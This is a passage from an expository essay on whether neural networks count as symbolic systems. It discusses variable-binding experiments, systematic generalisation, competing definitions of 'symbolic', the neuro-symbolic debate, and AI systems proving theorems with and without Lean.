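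With 100 tokens and two rules, the networks solved new problems with about 95% accuracy, but the switch worked only 5% of the time. With ten rules, the switch worked 95% of the time, so more varied data led to a different mechanism. Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which each token appeared only as an A or only as a B, then tested them with these roles reversed. The networks failed this test when trained with 100 tokens but coped when trained with 10,000.

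A network without attention heads also passed the switching test every time, so attention is not necessary for whatever this test measures, although nobody yet knows how that network solves the problem. A successful switch is limited evidence of symbols, because an on-off signal could carry the distinction between ABA and ABB. The result is more interesting because the network then chooses the right token from a new pair, which means the signal affects a process that works with arbitrary tokens. Li and Webb's transformers contained only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama3-70B and applied the rule differently, so the larger model's mechanism is not the only one possible.

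### Structured codes and failures with new combinations

Many studies have found that neural networks have difficulty with new combinations, which they should handle easily if they encode structure so regularly. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks learned to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

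Some tests of systematicity are easier to pass than they seem. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses Hadley's 1994 distinction between weak and strong systematicity. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences in which every word is in a position where the system has met it before. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle words in positions where it has never met them, including in embedded clauses. A network that understands "Mary loves John" after training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" need only be weakly systematic, because it has already met Mary as a subject and John as an object.

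SCAN, the set of commands that Soulos and colleagues used, has versions of different difficulty. In one version, the test commands are chosen at random, and Vegner and colleagues suspect that even 2% of the data may show every word in every position. A harder version leaves "jump" out of all longer commands during training, then tests the network on "run twice and jump". The network that Soulos and colleagues analysed got about 98% of a random selection right, so it could still fail the harder version despite its structured codes.

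McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network can have regular codes and still generalise badly because training may produce regular codes only for the combinations it includes. In the cats and dogs example, the formula determines what the code for "hedgehog" as object ought to be, but the network has to produce that code with its own weights. If training never included that combination, it may not have adjusted the weights to do so. This is consistent with the results for withheld pairs, since the networks had already been trained on those pairs.

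Vegner and colleagues add that a system may have systematic representations that a later component fails to use. A network may also perform well without such representations. Li and Webb's networks with 100 tokens and two rules solved most new problems, but the switching test detected almost no sign of a variable. A network's success or failure on a benchmark therefore does not prove whether it is symbolic under this test.

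Many of the best-known failures come from small networks trained on a single artificial task, so we can't infer from them how often today's large language models make such mistakes. Russin and colleagues think that training on huge and varied collections of text may teach a network to learn new combinations, much as training on a series of different tasks has done for some small networks. Consistent with this, Li and Webb found that variety in the data mattered more than the type of network.

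### Is structure necessary and sufficient?

The dashboard light for low oil pressure is a symbol in Peirce's sense, although it has no parts to rearrange. On that view, a symbol doesn't need combinatorial structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow for this in a footnote that distinguishes theories with symbols from theories with symbol *systems*. Only symbol systems require combinatorial structure.

Even in a Lisp program, the name `socrates` has no internal structure that matters to an inference. It differs from the dashboard light because the program can put it into larger expressions. The requirement therefore concerns what a system can do with its elements, not their internal structure.

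A traffic-light controller is harder to classify. It cycles from `green` to `yellow` to `red`, and these names are discrete and arbitrary, but it never combines them into larger expressions. Like the two-state thermostat, it is a symbol system by Rosenbloom's minimal definition. But if symbolic computation means transforming expressions according to how their parts are arranged, then it requires combinatorial structure, which the controller lacks.

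Whether structure is sufficient depends partly on the processes that operate on it. Suppose someone makes a picture by placing a cut-out cat to the left of a cut-out dog. The pieces are reusable, and swapping them produces a different scene. If a program only blurs the finished picture, the structure doesn't affect what the program does, so the picture fails the second half of the test. But another program might find the cut-outs, copy them and rearrange them according to which is on the left. With that program, the picture passes both halves, even though its elements resemble what they stand for.

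Fodor later argued that pictures differ from sentences because there is no privileged way to divide a picture. Any piece of a photograph of a cat shows a piece of the cat, whereas "cats ch" is not a meaningful part of "cats chase dogs". The argument holds for ordinary photographs but not for the collage, which the second program always divides in the same way. People who think symbols must be arbitrary can still refuse to call the cut-outs symbols, but this adds a requirement to the structural test.

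Tensor products raise a similar problem. Suppose the roles are "kitchen" and "bedroom" and the fillers are their temperatures, 21.3 and 18 degrees. We can bind each temperature to its room, add the results and recover both numbers exactly, so the formula fits perfectly. A heating system could also use the result to respond differently depending on which room is colder. But the fillers are continuous quantities, and two thermometers would provide the same information.

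McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by using letters, words and whole numbers as fillers, but they note that the formula also allows continuous fillers and blends like Smolensky's gradient symbols. So to show that a network is symbolic in the way a theorem prover is, we must find roles and fillers and also show that the fillers belong to types the network can tell apart and reuse. The successful edits suggest that GPT-OSS-20b can do this with words and numbers, but each edit swapped one whole item for another or moved an item to a different position. An edit that went only halfway from 3 to 8 would show whether the model settles on a definite number or treats the filler as a quantity.

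## How the choice of criterion decides whether a neural network is symbolic

The successful edits to GPT-OSS-20b are evidence of combinatorial structure. Someone who thinks people must be able to read a symbol, or must have programmed it, could accept all these results and still deny that the model is symbolic. The table below applies the five criteria to seven cases. It uses a weak standard for meaning, by which an element is meaningful if it stands for something to the system's users.

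| Case | Readable | Hand-programmed | Meaningful | Discrete | Combinatorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same prover with arbitrary names | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Decision tree learned from examples | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Engineer-tuned heater control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Language model's text tokens | Mostly | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Disputed |
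| Language model's internal vectors | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Language model with a proof checker | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The renamed prover's names are meaningful if their meaning comes from the programmer, who knows that `G1` used to be `bird`. But if users must be able to tell from a name what it stands for, the names lost their meaning when the English words were replaced.

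A person chose the decision tree's attributes, such as humidity, and a program chose the questions and their order. The arrangement matters because whatever uses the tree has to follow its branches. But the tree has no variables, so it cannot express a rule such as "the first item is the same as the third". The heater's formula is easy to read, although a sceptic could object that it is only in the engineer's notes.

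Some text tokens, such as "un", are readable and meaningful, while others, such as "h", mean very little on their own. An algorithm usually chooses the tokens by how often letters occur together, but it counts them in text that people wrote, so it is debatable whether tokens are programmed by hand. A sequence of tokens records word order, but whether that order matters depends on the system that reads the sequence.

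The entries for the model's vectors are the most disputed. Philosophers disagree about whether the vectors mean anything, few experiments have tested how sharply separate they are, and the good evidence for combinatorial structure comes from a limited range of tasks. The last row combines a checker written by people with a model produced by training. The formal proofs that pass between them are meaningful, discrete and combinatorial, but this doesn't settle the doubts about the model's vectors. Each line of such a proof is readable, but the whole proof may be far too long to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

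The criteria classify the cases differently. The heater and the original prover count as symbolic under readability, but the renamed prover does not. All three count under hand programming. Discreteness includes both provers and excludes the heater, but it also includes text tokens, regardless of what a system does with them.

### An argument with two meanings of "symbolic"

Because the columns differ, an argument can go wrong if "symbolic" changes its meaning halfway through. For example:

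1. Neural networks are not symbolic.
2. Only symbolic systems generalise systematically.
3. Therefore, neural networks cannot generalise systematically.

The conclusion follows if "symbolic" means the same in both premises. But people often accept the first premise because nobody can read a network's weights, or because nobody programmed them, and the second because systematic generalisation seems to require reusable parts. These reasons rely on different meanings of "symbolic", so accepting both premises for these reasons is equivocation.

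| Meaning of "symbolic" | Are networks not symbolic? | Do only symbolic systems generalise systematically? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | True of most networks | False, since the renamed prover generalises as well as the original |
| Hand-programmed | True of trained networks | False, since the learned rules for finding a list's last element work for lists of any length |
| Combinatorial | Varies from network to network | Plausible |

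The second premise is false under either of the first two meanings. The argument is serious under the third, but we have to examine a network before we can assert the first premise. The conclusion may still be true of particular networks, such as those that had trouble with "hedgehog" as an object.

The public debate about neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods, has the same problem. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes symbolic AI as based on formal rules and logical relationships between concepts. In the article, computer scientist Brandon Colelough recommends it because people can understand it. Richard Sutton, another computer scientist, warns against adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element" to neural networks.

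Sutton's warning is based on his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson", which argued that methods built on human insight have repeatedly lost to methods that use large amounts of computing power for search and learning. That record is evidence against hand-crafted knowledge, but not against symbols that a machine discovers for itself, which the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao hopes for in the same article as Sutton's warning. Search appears on both sides of the debate, since Sutton counts it among the winning methods and Scientific American describes the chess program Stockfish as searching a symbolic tree of moves.

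Gary Marcus, the best-known advocate of neuro-symbolic AI, also uses the word in more than one way. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he lists three ideas that he thinks AI needs from the symbolic tradition:

- operations on variables, as in *y* = 3*x* + 2, which work for any value of *x*
- structured representations, in which "horse rides astronaut" differs systematically from "astronaut rides horse"
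- database-like records that distinguish individuals from kinds

The first two are combinatorial, and Marcus expects them to help systems generalise. In 2026, he made a different kind of argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with a language model. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* attributes the tool's success to its being neuro-symbolic. His main evidence is a 3,167-line component made up largely of if-then conditions, with 486 branch points.

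Such a component is discrete and hand-programmed, and it probably uses variables, as nearly all software does. But a long list of conditions for situations that programmers anticipated is close to the opposite of a rule that covers new situations. The number of branches is therefore not evidence that Claude Code works well for the reasons Marcus gave in 2025.

### Symbols at the input

People can also be too quick to call a network symbolic. A language model works with symbols in the sense that it reads and writes discrete tokens. This doesn't show that it reasons by applying rules to structured expressions, as a theorem prover does. Someone who draws that conclusion has switched from using "symbol" for a discrete element to using it for an element of a combinatorial system.

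A simple program shows why the conclusion does not follow. It rates film reviews by adding up a score for each word, with 2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and −1 for "not". "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" both get 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. The input consists of discrete words in a definite order, but the program ignores their order and works by addition, like a slide rule.

A language model that writes out its reasoning can record an intermediate result as text and read it again many steps later. The text is a discrete, structured record, so the model and its text together may be doing symbolic computation. This doesn't settle whether the computation inside the model between one token and the next is also symbolic.

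Mathematical proofs also support this conclusion. Researchers have proved that some whole classes of neural networks are equivalent to systems of logic, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) explain in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*. One such class is Hopfield networks, whose units switch on and off until they settle into a stable state. In the corresponding logic, each sentence has a penalty for being false, and the preferred situation is the one with the lowest total penalty.

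Suppose the sentences are "it is raining" (penalty 3), "if it is raining, the road is wet" (penalty 2) and "the road is dry" (penalty 1).

| Situation | False sentences | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet road | Third | 1 |
| Rain, dry road | Second | 2 |
| No rain, dry road | First | 3 |
| No rain, wet road | First and third | 4 |

The logic's preferred answer is therefore rain and a wet road. A network can find the same answer with two units, *R* for rain and *W* for a wet road, each either 0 or 1. The total penalty is 3 − *R* + *W* − 2*RW*. If the network keeps switching whichever unit lowers the penalty, it ends with both units at 1 from any starting point.

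The equivalence is exact, but it depends on our reading one unit as rain and the other as a wet road. We could just as well read them as "Socrates is human" and "Socrates is mortal". D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that without a principled way of matching networks with logic, every network represents all possible logical knowledge.

Even a principled match between a network and a logical rule can be easy to achieve. Networks that classify pictures usually end by selecting the label with the highest score, so their answers satisfy the rule that exactly one label applies. d'Avila Garcez and Odense count this as encoding logic, although a network with random weights would satisfy the rule too. They suggest that the contrast between neural and symbolic may be a misinterpretation. That is reasonable if "symbolic" means "describable in logic", but the rain network has no separate expression for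 "if it is raining, the road is wet" that it could copy or use elsewhere.

### Eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism

People who all use the combinatorial criterion can still disagree about how symbols and networks are related. McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions.

Eliminativists think the success of neural networks lets us drop symbols from theories of the mind. McCoy and colleagues attribute this view to David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland, who led the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. Eliminativists may grant that a grammar or a logic roughly summarises what people do, as "the market is nervous" summarises the decisions of many traders. Their position gains support when a network performs well but nobody can find reusable parts in it, or when changing the supposed parts has no effect. Some of Li and Webb's small networks fit this description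 fairly well.

Implementationalists hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) took this view, and McCoy and colleagues also cite Marcus (1998). On this view, a network implements its symbols the way a computer chip implements the Lisp program it runs. The best evidence would be a mechanism that gives the same results whatever words fill its variables, and whose errors don't depend on the content of those words. The attention heads in Llama3-70B come close, but their outputs still contain some information about the particular words.

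Limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. On this view, symbols help explain how a network works, but an exact theory also has to describe the deviations. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, favour this view partly because their edits usually succeeded, but less reliably than they would in a true symbol system.

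This evidence is weaker than it looks. An edit can fail because the network is only approximately symbolic, or because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted their formula imperfectly. If someone used a faulty dictionary to edit a Lisp program, some edits would fail too.

A better test would measure how the deviations change as networks approach some limit. If the deviations shrank steadily as networks got larger, trained longer or calculated more precisely, eliminativists would struggle to explain it. If the deviations levelled off and followed a pattern, they might be useful to the network. McCoy and colleagues suggest that deviations could help it combine strict rules with the fuzzier parts of language. They list several possible limits, including unlimited training, unlimited size and zero noise, but do not say which one they mean. Nobody can fully test the view until they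 choose one.

Different networks may also need different answers. There is no reason why one position should be right about a two-unit Hopfield network, a hand-compiled transformer and GPT-OSS-20b.

### Behaviour that no longer identifies the mechanism

Psychologists can't edit a person's brain activity as McCoy and colleagues edited vectors, so they have mostly inferred mental symbols from behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this inference has become unsafe because neural networks now behave in similar ways. They discuss three kinds of behaviour.

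Compositionality is the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to be in their training data. Image generators can draw a person made of the letters O, H and Y, but they sometimes attach a property to the wrong object or struggle with rare combinations.

Productivity is the ability to produce and understand new structures. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Many networks handle very long inputs poorly, but so do people. Few readers understand "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped" on first reading, and linguists usually attribute this to limited memory rather than a lack of grammar.

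An inductive bias is anything that leads a learner to prefer some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. For example, given that "1, 2 → 3" is valid, one learner might guess "3, 4 → 5" because it also continues a count, while another might guess "3, 4 → 3" because it reuses familiar characters. People learn a language from only about 10 to 100 million words, whereas large language models train on trillions. Models trained on as little text as people receive are much less capable.

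Meta-learning can give networks stronger biases. The network is trained on many small learning tasks, each with a few examples followed by test questions, so that it gets better at using the examples to answer the questions. If the tasks always sort objects by shape, for instance, the network becomes biased towards using shape to learn new categories. Networks trained in this way have learned artificial formal languages from a few examples, a task that earlier researchers thought required built-in symbols.

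Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that networks match people in every respect, since small changes in spelling or tone can still change a model's answers unexpectedly. But they insist on holding people to the same standard, and people are not perfectly systematic either. Both people and language models are less accurate at judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with world knowledge. On some tasks, meta-learning networks predict people's varied answers better than purely symbolic models do.

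Marr's levels of analysis explain how symbols could matter without being part of the mechanism. Griffiths and colleagues use his example of a bird. Aerodynamics explains why wings can keep it in the air, while its feathers, muscles and bones explain how it flies. Similarly, logic or grammar might describe the problem a mind solves (the computational level) without describing the steps it takes to solve that problem (the algorithmic level).

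To multiply 23 by 47, a pupil using the written method adds 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 40 = 920 to get 1,081. A slide rule gives about 1,080 by placing two lengths end to end. Arithmetic describes the problem in both cases, but only the pupil works with digits. Someone who saw only rounded answers could not tell the two methods apart.

The slide rule and the pupil are easier to tell apart by their errors. The slide rule is often off by a small amount, whereas a pupil who forgets to carry the 2 from 3 × 7 = 21 gets a partial product of 141 instead of 161, and a final answer of 1,061 instead of 1,081. Griffiths and colleagues therefore recommend comparing people and networks on errors, reaction times and explanations as well as accuracy.

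They also point out that the networks they discuss learned from data produced by symbolic systems, including natural language, mathematics, computer code and artificial formal languages. Some developers also use symbolic programs to check a model's answers during training. This supports a role for symbols at the computational level, because the networks are learning to approximate those systems. It also leaves open whether a network could develop the same abilities without such data. Children hear language and learn arithmetic at school, but they learn to speak without reading millions of computer programs.

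The argument against inferring mental symbols from behaviour depends on there being networks that behave systematically without using symbols. Trained networks are clearly non-symbolic by the readability or hand-programming criterion. But brains are not readable or hand-programmed either, so those criteria would rule out mental symbols in people without any experiment. Whether the networks are symbolic by the combinatorial criterion depends on measurements like those of McCoy, who is an author of both papers.

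If every network that behaves systematically contained combinatorial codes, the old inference from systematic behaviour to symbols would regain strength. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-OSS-20b seems to have such codes, but some of Li and Webb's small networks did well with little sign of variables. Griffiths and colleagues call for new evidence or a better understanding of how networks produce systematic behaviour.

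### Olympiad problems with and without Lean

Mathematics is a good test case because its proofs are symbolic by every criterion except, sometimes, readability. AI developers have also approached it both with and without a built-in symbolic system.

In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. After people translated the problems into formal languages, the systems solved four of the six and scored 28 of 42 points, one point below a gold medal (Google DeepMind, 2025).

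AlphaProof learned to construct proofs in Lean by reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards success (described briefly in Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025)). A neural network generates steps, Lean carries out the valid ones and rejects the rest, and the system searches through the possible continuations. For example, to prove "B and A" from "A and B", the network might generate a step that splits the goal in two. Lean would then return two smaller goals, B and A, each of which follows directly.

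The 2025 system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, received the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that it had "operated end-to-end in natural language", according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*. The system solved five problems within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold. A system from OpenAI achieved the same score.

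In 2026, AI systems settled open research problems, some using a formal language and some without one. General-purpose language models found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about polynomials that had been open for almost 90 years, and disproved the unit distance conjecture, which was about 80 years old. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Horváth, Ferrauiolo and colleagues, 2026) presented a system in which language models propose strategies and Lean verifies each step. The system solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also relied on Lean.

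### Lampinen and Marcus on the same results

Andrew Lampinen, who co-wrote the paper on symbolic behaviour with Santoro, thinks these successes support the neural network tradition. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Lampinen (2026) argues that people are not naturally good at formal logic but are good at recognising patterns, so they write equations down to turn a hard problem into a series of easy steps. With practice, they can do some of the steps in their heads, but imperfectly. Lampinen thinks language models use symbols in much the same way, as external tools.

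Part of his evidence is that people make mistakes in mathematics. In his first published study, participants worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, and then answered questions about the general rules. Their answers were close to chance. Professional mathematicians make mistakes too, and the Jacobian conjecture was notorious for its many false proofs. Such errors would be surprising if human reasoning were built on a reliable symbol system. They are weaker evidence against a less reliable one, since a person may have the right rule and still lose track of a long calculation.

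He also points out that DeepMind's olympiad results improved when its system no longer had to reason in Lean. This shows that a formal language is unnecessary at this level, but not that removing Lean caused the improvement, because the 2025 system also had a different model and different training. Its written proofs still consisted of words and formulas in meaningful arrangements, so it had given up formal checking but kept symbols in the combinatorial sense.

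Marcus sees the same history as a success for neuro-symbolic AI. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count both DeepMind's 2024 olympiad systems and language models that run code as neuro-symbolic. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) gives much of the credit for solving it to Alpöge's guidance, to Lean, which he calls a symbolic AI system, and to mathlib, Lean's library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University takes a related view in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), describing the key to general intelligence as combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. Lampinen could accept much of that, as long as the precision can come from a tool.

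Several of their differences are about facts:

- **What the 2025 systems used.** Ernest Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, noted that neither company had explained how its system worked. DeepMind said it had trained Deep Think on theorem-proving data, among other things. Symbolic checkers may have been involved in training, as The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* points out. The companies could settle this by publishing the details.
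- **How much the tools contribute.** Researchers could give the same model the same problems and computing time, with and without Lean or a code interpreter. To test the effect on training, they would also have to train two otherwise identical models, only one of which had feedback from a checker.
- **What happens inside the model.** A model that never calls a tool could still contain variables and structured codes. If it does, "symbol systems are external tools" is at best half of the explanation.
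- **Whether the success will spread.** Marcus expects formal checking to help less outside mathematics, because few other fields can verify answers so easily. Results in medicine or business will show whether he is right.

In his 2025 essay, Marcus cites evidence that tools help models solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of rings between three pegs, one ring at a time, without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. Models that had to list the moves without running code broke down at about eight rings, which require 2<sup>8</sup> − 1 = 255 moves. Models that could write a program did much better. Lampinen can accept this result, since he also thinks that tools help.

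Their other main difference is over the word "neuro-symbolic". Marcus applies it to any language model that calls a code interpreter, and endorses AI researcher François Chollet's remark that this is obviously correct. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus more cautiously call it debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver. Under the broad usage, most of today's AI agents are neuro-symbolic. This usage classifies products clearly, and it excludes systems such as GPT-2, which Marcus describes as a pure language model. But we can't tell from the label whether the network or the tool did the difficult part of the work.

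Lampinen uses "symbol system" more narrowly, for the classical systems of logic and programming, although he says in a footnote that he regards symbols as subjective and graded. He also counts only the network as the intelligent system and leaves Lean out, just as we would not usually call a mathematician's notebook part of the mathematician. Marcus includes everything that helps produce the answer. Both agree that the model and Lean together manipulate symbols, and Lampinen describes writing equations on paper as real symbol processing, perhaps the main kind that people do.
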